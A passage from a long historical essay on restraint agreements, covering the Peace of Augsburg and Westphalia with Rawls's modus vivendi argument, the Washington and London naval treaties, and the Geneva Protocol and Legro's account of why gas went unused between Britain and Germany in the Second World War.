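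### From Cologne to Prague

What Catholics feared happened in 1582, when the archbishop of Cologne, Gebhard Truchsess von Waldburg, became a Protestant and tried to keep his territory. The cathedral clergy elected Ernst of Bavaria in his place, and the two fought over the electorate from 1583 to 1588. Ernst won with the help of Spanish troops. Most Lutheran princes gave Gebhard little help, partly because he had chosen Calvinism. A similar struggle over the bishopric of Strasbourg followed.

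The Empire had no neutral authority to settle such disputes about what the peace meant. Brady describes how religious tension crippled the supreme court and the regional bodies that were supposed to enforce the peace, and how the Diet stopped meeting after 1613. Catholics usually had a majority in the Diet, so Protestants had little reason to accept its votes on religion.

Protestants then began to fear how the peace was enforced. In 1606, Protestants in Donauwörth, a mostly Protestant free city, attacked a Catholic procession. The emperor outlawed the city and chose the Catholic Duke Maximilian of Bavaria to punish it, although Donauwörth lay outside Bavaria's region. Maximilian occupied the city in 1607, kept it as security for his costs and began making it Catholic. Catholics could say that the city had been punished for breaking the peace, but to Protestants the emperor seemed to be using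 the peace to take a city from them.

At the next Diet, in 1608, Protestants asked for the peace to be confirmed, but Catholics wanted to link this to the return of church lands. Several Protestant delegations walked out. That May, Protestant princes formed the Protestant Union, a military alliance under the Calvinist Elector Palatine. Catholic princes formed the Catholic League in July 1609. Both alliances claimed to be defensive, but each gave the other side a reason to arm.

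The war began in Bohemia, and CCEL's *Westphalia, Peace of* treats the religious situation there as its immediate cause. In 1609, the Bohemian Protestants took advantage of Emperor Rudolf II's quarrel with his brother Matthias to obtain a letter from Rudolf guaranteeing their freedom of worship. In May 1618, Protestants who accused the government of breaking its promises threw two of its governors out of a window in Prague Castle. The next year the rebels offered the crown to Frederick V, the Elector Palatine and head of the Union. The League's army defeated him in 1620, and the fighting spread through Germany.

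### Did the peace delay the war or store it up?

Historians give the peace different amounts of credit. *Augsburger Religionsfrieden 1555*, a handbook chapter, says it ended decades of conflict but was full of omissions and ambiguities that led to many later disputes. Brady thinks people have exaggerated its importance as a symbol of liberal peacemaking, and that it was exactly what it claimed to be, a temporary arrangement until a religious settlement that never came. It was a success within limits by that more modest standard.

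The best reason to think the Peace of Augsburg delayed a war is that the Empire stayed out of the religious wars that broke out in neighboring France and the Netherlands in the 1560s. The comparison isn't exact, since German princes already had far more independence than French nobles and could separate the faiths by territory.

The signatories of the treaty that ended the war, however, said that grievances between estates of the two confessions had "mainly been the cause and occasion of the present war", in the translation by German History in Documents and Images. This diplomatic statement leaves out a good deal. The revolt started over a promise made in 1609, in a kingdom with a marginal place in the Empire's politics, according to Schmidt's *The Peace of Westphalia as fundamental law of the complementary Empire-State*.

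The two views are compatible. The peace probably postponed a general war, and its disputed terms later made a local revolt much harder to contain. The delegates may not have been able to do better. If they had insisted on settling the bishoprics in 1555, they might well have reached no agreement at all.

### What the 1648 settlement repaired

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the war in 1648, confirmed the Peace of Augsburg and rewrote the parts that had failed.

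| | After 1555 | After 1648 |
|---|---|---|
| Faiths covered | Catholic and Lutheran | Catholic, Lutheran and Calvinist |
| Church lands | Lutherans keep most of what they took before 1552; both sides dispute the rest | Whoever held them on 1 January 1624 keeps them |
| A bishop who changes faith | Loses office if he leaves the Catholic church, though Lutherans reject this rule | Loses office whichever faith he leaves |
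| Subjects who dissent | Conform or emigrate | Keep any worship they had in 1624; others may worship at home |
| Religious disputes in the Diet | Majority vote, which Protestants contest | Agreement between a Catholic and a Protestant group |

The reference date made the question who held a monastery on one particular day, so nobody had to decide whether a prince had been entitled to seize it in 1570. People could still argue over the records, but the rule drew an obvious line that both sides could recognise, which is the quality Schelling looked for in unwritten limits.

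The new reservation applied to both sides. It also covered a bishop who converted together with his cathedral clergy, a case the old one had left out. A bishopric would now keep the religion it had in 1624, so neither side could gain one by converting its bishop.

Subjects gained some protection from their rulers. Brady says that princes could no longer force dissenters to emigrate, but Schmidt says they still could with three years' notice. The agreement's text seems to support Schmidt, because it sets out what a subject may do with his property if his lord orders him to leave. Schmidt also notes that most of the Habsburg lands were exempt.

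In the Diet, Catholics and Protestants could now deliberate separately on religious questions, so neither could outvote the other. Either side could easily have caused a deadlock by calling almost any dispute religious, but according to Schmidt, the estates rarely used the procedure. They usually reached a compromise beforehand or put off decisions that might have broken the system. The supreme court was similarly balanced, with 26 judges nominated by the emperor and the Catholic estates and 24 by the Protestants.

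The settlement was still a truce between faiths whose followers hoped to prevail. It says that if religious differences cannot be overcome, "which God forbid", its terms will last for ever. It also bars all faiths except the three it names.

### Rawls on why such a truce is fragile

The American philosopher John Rawls used the example of sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants to explain what is wrong with agreements of this kind. He set out the argument in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) and later developed it in a chapter of the same name in *Political Liberalism* (1993).

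Rawls starts with a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Sensible negotiators will write it so that neither state gains by breaking it, and each state will comply partly to protect its reputation for keeping treaties. But both remain ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense if circumstances change. Rawls calls such an arrangement a *modus vivendi*, and he thinks social peace is just as fragile when it rests only on a convergence of interests.

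He calls the alternative an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions or philosophies support the same political principles for their own moral reasons. His test is whether a group would continue to support the principles if it became dominant. He argues that sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test, because both believed that rulers should repress heresy and either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough.

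In 1629, after a run of Catholic victories, Emperor Ferdinand II issued the Edict of Restitution, which ordered Protestants to return the church lands they had taken since 1552. He presented the edict as enforcing the Peace of Augsburg. A side that becomes dominant may not need to renounce an ambiguous agreement, because it can impose its own reading. Much of the earlier breakdown came from disputed terms, weak courts and each side's fear of what the other might do, rather than from a shift in strength.

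### How a truce can become a principle

Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could turn into an agreement based on principle. He describes how people might first accept liberal rights reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war, and later come to believe in them over several generations.

This can happen because most people do not derive all their politics from a complete system of beliefs. They can come to value an arrangement without deciding how it fits with their religion. If they later notice a conflict, they may adjust the religious doctrine rather than give up the arrangement. Politics also becomes less threatening when basic rights are no longer open to bargaining, and people begin to trust others when they see them keep the rules. Rawls suggests that it is hard to believe in the damnation of people with whom one has long cooperated on fair terms.

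The Peace of Augsburg was a poor starting point for the process Rawls describes, which begins with rights for individuals. The peace gave rights mainly to rulers. It also kept the faiths apart, except in cities that had both. A Lutheran in Saxony could live peacefully without ever dealing with a Catholic, which reduced friction but left little chance for trust to develop.

More signs of the change he describes appear after 1648. Schmidt points out that freedom of conscience was now a right that subjects could defend in court, and that by 1769 the jurist Johann Jacob Moser counted religious freedom among the basic rights of people in Germany. But progress was slow. Brady reports that about 10,500 Lutherans left the lands of the archbishop of Salzburg in 1730 and 1731 rather than become Catholics. Their expulsion was illegal under the settlement, and he calls them the Empire's last religious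 exiles.

### Is a modus vivendi enough?

Some philosophers think that Rawls asks for too much. John Gray, the best known of them, defends modus vivendi as an aim in its own right. Ferrara explains in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* that Gray and Rawls agree that any worthwhile life requires certain basic goods. But Rawls thinks these goods are compatible, while Gray thinks that they often conflict, and that even rights do. If Gray is right, people could agree on a list of basic rights and still have to bargain over which should give way.

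Other defenders argue that a political order can be legitimate without shared moral principles. They value a modus vivendi partly because it lets people accept an arrangement for their own reasons, including religious ones, without translating them into terms that everyone shares. A sixteenth-century Lutheran could sign the Peace of Augsburg while believing that Catholic doctrine was false, but he would have had to say something he did not believe to join an overlapping consensus.

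Ferrara replies that Gray misreads Rawls, who meant the overlapping consensus as an ideal to work towards and a standard for judging real societies. On this reading, Gray and Rawls disagree less than they seem to, because Rawls could accept that a truce was the best option available in 1555 and still say that something better was possible later.

They still differ over whether a truce can survive a change in the balance of power, and the settlement of 1648 offers some evidence. The Palatinate passed to a Catholic line in 1685, and the elector of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697. This gave Catholics a large majority among the electors, yet no general religious war followed. The spread of toleration may partly explain this, but a ruler who converted could also no longer impose his new faith on his subjects' churches, so his conversion mattered much less than Gebhard's had in Cologne. Schmidt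 similarly says that the new rules removed the basis for expanding a faith by political means.

This suggests that a modus vivendi can outlast a shift in power if its terms limit what the stronger side can gain from the shift. The case isn't a clean test, because Protestant states such as Brandenburg-Prussia still had strong armies, which preserved part of the balance Rawls had in mind.

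## The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a naval treaty in Washington in February 1922 that capped their battleships. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships. Any of the five countries could end the Washington treaty at the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and seven years later it attacked American and British forces in the Pacific.

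### What the three powers wanted

Only the United States, Britain and Japan still had large navies after the First World War, and their aims in the western Pacific conflicted. Japan wanted to dominate East Asia. Its naval planners asked for a fleet that could deter or defeat an American intervention there while Japan dealt with Chinese nationalism and the new Soviet state on the mainland. The United States held the Philippines and Guam and wanted to stop other powers from gaining new privileges in China. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), the American and Japanese navies each saw the other as their most likely enemy.

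Britain had an empire to supply by sea and believed it needed the strongest navy in the world. But President Woodrow Wilson had begun building what he called "incomparably the greatest navy in the world" for the United States. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, this angered the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, who "would pawn his shirt rather than allow America to dominate the seas".

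Britain and Japan could not afford the naval arms race. Japan's naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of government spending, and its economy shrank by more than 8 per cent in 1921. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had won approval for the new ships, said he was at his wit's end. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921. British leaders expected to lose a race against the United States, and Lloyd George feared that Washington would also demand harsh terms for repaying Britain's war debt.

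The United States could have afforded to keep building warships, but Congress did not want to pay. It voted overwhelmingly for a resolution asking the president to invite Britain and Japan to cut their building programmes. President Warren Harding wanted the ships and thought a conference might help him get them. If Britain and Japan rejected a generous offer, voters would blame them for the arms race and Congress would find it harder to refuse the money. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who discussed the plan with Harding, did not believe for a moment that either country would accept.

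### The Washington terms

On the first day of the conference, 12 November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the delegates by naming the capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers) that each country should give up. His plan covered 66 ships, some old and some unfinished. Three months later the five powers agreed to ceilings in the ratio he had proposed. The text is in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

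| Ceiling, in tons | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The other main terms were:

- No power could start a new capital ship for ten years, except for two British ships and a few French and Italian replacements.
- No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.
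- Other warships, apart from carriers, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. The treaty set no limit on how many of these a country could build.
- The United States, Britain and Japan could not build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, or strengthen the ones they had.

The treaty had no inspectors. Each power had to tell the others when it laid the keel of a new capital ship or carrier and how large the ship would be. This was probably enough for the largest ships, which were hard to hide, but a ship's true weight was harder to check from outside.

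The same conference produced two political agreements. In one, the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect each other's Pacific islands, which also ended the alliance between Britain and Japan. In the other, eight powers promised China not to seek new exclusive rights there. These agreements eased some of the disputes behind the naval race, so the Washington treaty is not a pure example of a limit on conduct. However, they did not settle which power would dominate the region.

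### Why Japan accepted 60 per cent

The hardest argument was over the size of Japan's navy relative to America's. Japanese planners had calculated that 70 per cent of American strength would be enough to win in the western Pacific, because the Americans would be fighting far from home. American planners had reached much the same conclusion, so they insisted on 60 per cent. If the ratio had been the only issue, the two navies would have been in pure conflict, since any figure that made one feel safer would have alarmed the other.

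Katō accepted 60 per cent in return for the freeze on fortifications. The freeze covered Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii or Singapore. It also covered Japan's outlying islands, including Formosa (now Taiwan), but not its home bases. An American fleet going to defend the Philippines would therefore have to travel about 8,500 kilometres from Hawaii and fight without a major dockyard nearby, while Japan's main bases were about 3,000 kilometres from Manila.

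The lack of American bases mattered more to Japan than the ratio. Suppose the United States has 100 ships and Japan has 60. If the lack of bases keeps just one American ship in seven out of the battle, about 86 are left, and Japan's 60 are again about 70 per cent of the fleet they face.

Hughes saw little loss in the freeze because he believed that Congress would never pay for large bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. *The National Interest* concludes that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the battleship limits and the freeze together as an attempt to make defence easier than attack. They made Japan and Hawaii easier to defend but the Philippines harder.

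Katō also accepted the treaty because it held back the United States, which could have built far more ships than Japan in an open race. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that mutual reductions would make the American fleet less of a threat. He thought avoiding war with America through diplomacy was the essence of national defence, and overruled the naval officers in his delegation who protested.

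Naval officers in Washington were unhappy too. The General Board, which advised the American navy, had proposed fleets about twice as large as those agreed. It "protested in vain against the cuts", according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*.

### Cruisers, Geneva and London

Once the treaty was in force, the United States scrapped or abandoned most of its new battleships and all six battlecruisers that Harding had wanted. It ended up with 18 capital ships and Britain with 20. Japan had planned 16 powerful new ones but kept only 10 in all, two of them from that programme. Each power could convert two hulls due to be scrapped into aircraft carriers. Japan's became the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

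The competition then moved to cruisers, which were smaller and faster than battleships. The treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and navies soon treated this maximum as the standard design. Pen and Sword's *Warships After London* describes a race to build these "treaty cruisers" and submarines, as France and Japan tried to make up for their weakness in capital ships. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, which had helped to win British support because Britain needed many of them to protect its trade routes. A treaty with such a limit might have prevented the cruiser race, but Britain might not have signed it.

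In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit the smaller warships whose total tonnage the 1922 treaty had left uncapped, but the talks failed because the Americans and the British could not agree on cruisers. Britain wanted many small cruisers. The United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could travel long distances, partly because the 1922 freeze on Pacific fortifications had left it with so few bases there. The two countries were much friendlier with each other than either was with Japan, so shared goals were not enough to produce an agreement. Their navies had different jobs, and a single tonnage cap would have suited one better than the other.

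Three years later in London, negotiators solved this by dividing cruisers into two classes with separate caps. The treaty allowed the United States more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones. The table lists each country's tonnage limits for the end of 1936, from the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

| Tons | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan's share of US tonnage |
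|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

The three powers also extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936 and agreed to take nine more capital ships out of service. That left the United States and Britain with 15 each and Japan with 9, exactly the 5:5:3 ratio that Hughes had proposed.

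The London limits were fairly loose. Eden Camp's *The London Naval Conference* points out that some were higher than the countries' existing fleets, so a navy could grow a good deal and still comply. France and Italy did not accept the caps on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain, the United States and Japan did, but each could exceed them if it felt threatened by new ships from a country that had not accepted the caps.

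### How Japan left

On paper, the London treaty gave Japan almost everything its navy wanted. The navy had demanded 70 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers. The treaty allowed 60 per cent, but the United States promised not to complete the last three of its 18 heavy cruisers before 1936, 1937 and 1938, so Japan would have about 72 per cent of the American tonnage in these ships until 1936. Its share of all the ships in the table was just under 70 per cent.

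Many naval officers were still furious. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi was running the navy ministry himself while the minister was in London, and his cabinet accepted the compromise. His opponents claimed that the cabinet had usurped the emperor's right to command the armed forces. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the government overcame resistance in parliament and compelled the Privy Council, which advised the emperor, to consider the treaty. Japan ratified it on 2 October 1930. Six weeks later, a nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station, and he died the following year.

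Japan resented the ratio partly because of the rank it implied. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* says that Japan was unhappy with its second-class status, which changing the number of cruisers could not fix. Politics in Japan was also changing. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and over the next few years the navy forced out many senior officers who had supported the treaties. In 1934 Japan demanded the same ceiling as Britain and the United States. They refused, and on 29 December Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty.

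Under the 1922 Washington treaty, one country's notice ended the agreement for all five. It ended on 31 December 1936, the same day the London treaty was due to expire, apart from the London treaty's rules on submarine warfare. Britain, the United States and France signed a replacement in 1936 (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). It did not cap total tonnage, and its members could depart from its other limits if a country outside the treaty exceeded them.

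Japan then built the *Yamato* and its sister ship, the most powerful battleships in the world, in great secrecy. But it laid down the first in November 1937, when the treaties no longer applied. The other powers had time to respond, because the notice period had given them two years' warning and a battleship took several more years to build.

### Did the treaties buy a decade of restraint?

The treaties clearly limited battleship building. Between the signing of the Washington treaty and the end of 1936, the United States, Britain and Japan together started two new battleships, both British and both allowed by the treaty. Britain laid down two more on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so, which suggests that the treaties had been holding it back.

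It is harder to say how much money the treaties saved, because that depends on how many ships the powers would have built without them. Takahashi Korekiyo, the Japanese prime minister, told parliament that because of the conference "we can reduce military expenditures and have a little surplus for the future". But Japan was already struggling to pay for its programme, Congress was hostile to naval spending, and the British press was attacking "squandermania", so the race would probably have slowed even without a treaty. Each government would still have had to guess when the others would stop, though, and Britain had been preparing to match whatever the Americans built. The powers later spent part of the savings on cruisers and submarines.

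The treaties' effect on the risk of war is less certain. According to 1914-1918-online, the naval limits and the agreement on Pacific islands together greatly reduced the likelihood of war in the region. This is plausible for the 1920s, but governments that wanted good relations and had little money might have stayed at peace without the treaties.

### Did they weaken the side that kept faith?

Critics of arms control often argue that limits favour the less scrupulous side. A democracy tends to keep an agreement in full, and its voters may see the agreement as a reason to spend less than it allows. A government that controls its press can build to the limit and cheat on the details.

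Eric Edelman, a former American defence official, points out in a 2021 brief for the think tank CSBA that the United States never built up to the levels the treaties allowed, and he thinks the negotiations encouraged this. The treaties set ceilings but did not require anyone to build, so Japan's strength in cruisers and destroyers rose relative to America's whenever Japan built up to its limit and the United States did not. Edelman also says that the freeze on bases in the Pacific caused severe operational problems for the American navy. *The Purposes of Arms Control* says that Japan and Germany cheated on their naval commitments.

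Most of this weakness came from choices the treaties did not require. Congress could have paid for more cruisers at any time. In March 1934, before Japan gave notice, it authorised the navy to build up to the treaty limits, so the limits could also serve as a target. The freeze ended with the treaty, but in 1939 the House still refused to pay for improvements to the harbour at Guam. Hughes seems to have been right that he was giving up bases Congress would not have funded.

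Many Japanese officers also believed that the treaties had weakened them, and the United States had far more industry to draw on in an unrestricted naval arms race. The treaties probably made it easier for American politicians to neglect the navy. But critics are comparing the treaties with unlimited American shipbuilding, which voters did not want to pay for during most of these years.

### Did they only record a balance that did not last?

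On the third reading, the treaties never restrained anyone very much, because they only recorded a balance of power that suited everyone in 1922, and they collapsed once that balance no longer suited Japan. Edelman's CSBA brief quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that countries "do not fight because they are armed" and that those most in need of arms control are the least able to agree on it. It also cites the historian Robert Kaufman's conclusion that arms limitation fails without a matching improvement in political relations.

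The Washington ratio did not match the fleets that existed in 1921, at least by Japan's count. Its delegates put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147 to 100 to 70.5. On those figures, Britain gave up a lead of almost half over the United States, and Japan's strength relative to the United States fell by about ten points. The agreed ratio seems closer to the one that would have resulted if the Americans had finished their ships. Even if a building race would have led to a similar result, the treaty spared Britain the expense of losing one.

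Gray's claim that the most hostile rivals cannot agree also fits 1922 poorly, since the American and Japanese navies were planning to fight each other. Kaufman argues more convincingly that the treaty worked while Japan's leaders wanted good relations with Britain and the United States, and ended after those leaders lost control.

Japan left the treaties while its economy was still much smaller than America's, and its departure freed the United States to build as much as it liked. This was unusual, because a side that leaves an agreement has usually outgrown it and expects to win without one. Takahashi, by then finance minister, said he would resist higher naval spending even if Japan left the treaties. Rebel soldiers murdered him in his bed in February 1936. The officers who now ran the navy disagreed with him about what Japan needed. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack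 on Pearl Harbor, looked forward to a day when Britain and the United States would be "kowtowing to us".

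## Bans on poison gas and biological weapons

The naval treaties limited how many ships each power could have, but for poison gas governments tried a simpler rule, that nobody should use it in war. Their first attempt failed in 1915. The second, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, held between the main European enemies of the Second World War, although both sides had large stocks. In 1972 governments went further and banned even the possession of biological weapons, but they did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

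### The declaration that failed in 1915

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, most European powers declared that they would not use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The declaration applied only to wars among states that had accepted it, and it stopped applying if any other state joined the war. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, said that nobody had yet built a working gas shell. He also thought it illogical to forbid gas while allowing torpedoes that could drown hundreds of sailors.

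On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Germany had accepted the 1899 Hague declaration against gas projectiles, but its defenders could argue that a cylinder is not a projectile and that the French had used tear gas first. Britain took five months to respond with its own gas. By common estimates, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured around a million during the war.

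The declaration covered only one way of delivering gas, so a government could start gas warfare while claiming to respect the text. The next agreement closed this loophole. Germany's enemies also had no gas ready to retaliate with, a problem governments addressed after 1918 by building up stocks.

### A promise not to go first

The Geneva Protocol came out of an arms trade conference held from 4 May to 17 June 1925, according to the UN disarmament office's *1925 Geneva Protocol*. France suggested a separate agreement against using poison gas in war, and Poland proposed extending it to bacteriological methods of warfare. The wording was much broader than in 1899. NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* (1925) shows that it bans the use in war of poisonous gases "and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices", however an army delivers them.

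Many governments ratified the Protocol on reciprocal terms. They attached reservations under which they were bound only towards other members, and only until an enemy or an enemy's ally used the banned weapons. NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, concludes that these reservations generally reduced the Protocol to a ban on first use.

The Protocol did not ban developing, making or storing gas, and NTI notes that it had no means of verification. The lack of verification mattered less than it would for a ban on possession, since soldiers usually know when they are attacked with gas. But a country could threaten to retaliate in kind only if it had gas of its own. The ban on use therefore depended on the stocks that the Protocol allowed, and it gave the least protection to countries that had none.

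### The record to 1945

Italy had ratified the Protocol by the time it invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and Ethiopia joined it that autumn. From December, Italian aircraft used mustard gas against Ethiopian soldiers and civilians. Ethiopia had no gas and hardly any aircraft. Emperor Haile Selassie described the attacks to the League of Nations in June 1936. The League's members had already declined to cut off Italy's oil, and within weeks of his speech they lifted the sanctions they had imposed.

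Japan used gas many times in China after 1937, and Japanese units also spread disease in several Chinese areas. The Geneva Protocol banned both kinds of weapons, but Japan had only signed it and did not ratify it until 1970. China could not retaliate with the same kinds of weapons.

Almost everyone in Europe expected gas attacks, and the British government had handed out about 38 million gas masks before the war began. Legro (1994) recounts in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* that Britain and Germany promised each other in 1939 not to use gas first, while both prepared to use it. Neither used it against the other's forces in nearly six years of war. The exceptions elsewhere in Europe were small or disputed. In 1939, for example, Polish defenders used mustard gas at a bridge near Jasło, killing German soldiers.

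This limit applied only to how armies fought each other. During the same years, the German government murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, with gas in its extermination camps.

### Fear of retaliation

The pattern of use fits the explanation that governments used gas when the victim could not retaliate in kind. In the province example, a state that used its weapon while the other side held back got 8 instead of 5. If the victim has no such weapon, the user can keep getting 8. If it does, both sides drop to 1 from the next round, and a steady 5 is better for any side that values the next round at least 3/7 (about 0.43) as much as the current one.

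This fear influenced British decisions. In 1942 reports left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China. The British Army preferred to ignore the reports, because retaliation might bring attacks on India, which was poorly defended against gas. That winter Stalin feared a German gas attack and asked Churchill for help. Churchill promised that the Allies would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. According to Legro, this alarmed the British chiefs of staff, who could not check whether a Soviet report of German gas was true. The promise gave Germany more reason not to use gas first, but it also meant that a false report from the eastern front could start a gas war over Britain.

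Germany had developed nerve agents, which the Allies did not have. Its experts wrongly thought the Allies probably had them too, and Germany gave up a possible advantage because it overestimated the Allies' ability to retaliate.

Retaliation explains the last months of the war less well. By April 1945 the German government had almost no future to protect, so the threat of later retaliation should have hardly mattered to it. Yet the German forces became more careful. They gave chemical stocks priority on scarce transport so that the Allies would not find a pretext for using gas. When an accident at a depot on 18 April contaminated the surrounding countryside, the military command recommended telling the Allies where the other stocks were, but Hitler refused. Legro also cites the historian Frederic Brown's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks that his officers did not carry out.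 If so, the threat of retaliation may still have deterred the officers, who could hope to outlive the regime.

A second difficulty is that Britain and Germany could also retaliate against each other's cities with ordinary bombs, yet fear of this restrained them only until the summer of 1940.

### Moral aversion

Gas disgusted many people in a way that artillery did not. The United States had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975. In 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt called gas inhumane and promised that the United States would never use it first. American planners later considered using it against Japanese island garrisons that could have done little to retaliate, but the United States kept the promise.

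Disgust at gas did not stop British leaders from considering its use in the Second World War. In June 1940 the head of the British Army proposed using it on German troops if they landed on British beaches, even if Germany had not used it first. In July 1944 Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded study of gas attacks on Germany, and complained about moralising. Humanitarian feeling also cannot explain why the German government held back from using gas.

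Moral objections to gas were also selective. Legro notes that Allied soldiers burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some on their own side thought using gas for the same task was illegitimate. Disgust probably mattered most before the war, when it helped discourage officers from building careers around gas and militaries from spending money on it. By 1939 few senior officers wanted to fight with gas.

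### Legro's comparison of three restraints

Legro's explanation centres on officers' lack of enthusiasm for gas. He compares gas with submarine warfare and the bombing of civilians, which governments had also tried to restrict between the wars. In 1930 the naval powers accepted rules that forbade submarines to sink merchant or passenger ships without first providing for the safety of the people on board, and they confirmed these rules in 1936. Governments also condemned the bombing of civilians but never agreed a treaty on it. When war came in 1939, Britain and Germany both wanted all three restraints to last.

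This makes for an unusually good comparison. The same two enemies were fighting the same war, so Legro can rule out differences in what was at stake. He concentrates on accidents, and asks why some of them led to escalation while the two governments brushed others aside. He tests four ideas:

- Friction, a term from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, means that war is confusing and mistakes are bound to happen. It predicts escalation where fighting is intense and information poor.
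- The security dilemma is the problem that one side's precautions frighten the other. It predicts escalation where striking first brings an advantage.
- Traditional organisation theory expects all armed forces to want freedom of action, and so to escalate whenever they have routines for using a weapon.
- Organisational culture, Legro's own explanation, refers to each service's beliefs about the right way to fight. He expects a service to seize on accidents with weapons it favours and play down accidents with weapons it dislikes.

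| Restraint | Britain's armed forces | Germany's armed forces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant and passenger ships | Saw little value in them | Built their submarine doctrine on them | Germany largely abandoned the limit by October 1939 |
| Bombing of civilians | Believed that bombing the enemy's homeland could win the war | Were less committed to it | Britain escalated after a German bombing error in August 1940 |
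| Gas | Disliked it | Disliked it | The limit held |

The submarine rules broke down first. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the captain of a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died. Hitler had ordered his submarines to obey the rules because he hoped to keep Britain and America out of a long war. The captain claimed he had mistaken the ship for an armed cruiser that was zigzagging without lights, but neither detail was true. The evening was clear, and he had come close enough to see the lifeboats. Legro thinks the captain was acting as he had been trained to, rather than meaning to kill passengers. The submarine corps taught its men to be aggressive and never miss a chance, and explained the rules only on the eve of war.

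Britain treated the sinking as deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the agreement. German submariners then used those measures to argue for unrestricted attacks. A few months later, a British submarine could have attacked the German liner *Bremen* but let it go because of the rules. Britain did not begin its own unrestricted attacks on German shipping until the spring of 1940.

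With bombing, the roles were reversed. German aircraft bombed London by mistake on the night of 24 August 1940, and Britain bombed Berlin the next night. Until then, Hitler had kept his air force from deliberately attacking London. Sustained bombing of the city began two weeks later. Legro traces the British response to the Royal Air Force, which had taught since the First World War that bombing would break an enemy's morale. He thinks the RAF's lobbying also changed the mind of Churchill, who had doubted this theory for years. When Churchill looked for a way to strike at Germany in 1940, the means available to Britain was its bomber force.

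Armies on both sides had reasons to dislike gas. British officers remembered it as a weapon of civilian chemists that made the battlefield harder to manage. The RAF could have dropped it, but did not want to divert funds and bomb loads to it. German commanders planned to win by moving fast, but gas slowed an advance, clogged supply lines and left many wounded who needed intensive care.

Many accidents could have started a gas war. After the deaths near Jasło, the German military assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but their superiors decided that perhaps a single gas bomb had fallen and did not pursue the matter.

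The Allies behaved similarly. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs, which the Allies had brought in case Germany used gas first. According to Legro, about 1,000 civilians died, along with soldiers, many of them from the poisoned air and water. The Allies censored the medical reports. When they could no longer keep the secret, they prepared a statement admitting the accident and repeating that they would not use gas first. At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied depot and released gas, which drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

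Legro tests the four ideas against seven episodes. Culture correctly predicts all seven. Traditional organisation theory, which predicts escalation every time, is right in three. Friction and the security dilemma each make a clear prediction in six episodes, and each is right in two.

### How much the comparison proves

The scores are impressive, but fear of retaliation is not one of the four ideas. Legro leaves strategic calculation out of the main test because he is studying escalation that neither government wanted. This is reasonable for the *Athenia* but less so for gas, where most people's first guess is that each side feared the other's stocks. Halder seems to have worried that publicity about Jasło might start a gas war, and so did the British officers who kept quiet about Japan. Dislike of gas, fear of it, or both could explain their worry.

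Legro's best reply is that in June 1944, when India was no longer in danger, the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence that Japan had used gas in China. He takes this as a sign of culture rather than calculation. But the Allies were landing in Normandy that month, and troops crowded onto a few beaches would have been vulnerable to gas, so the chiefs had a practical reason to avoid making gas warfare more acceptable.

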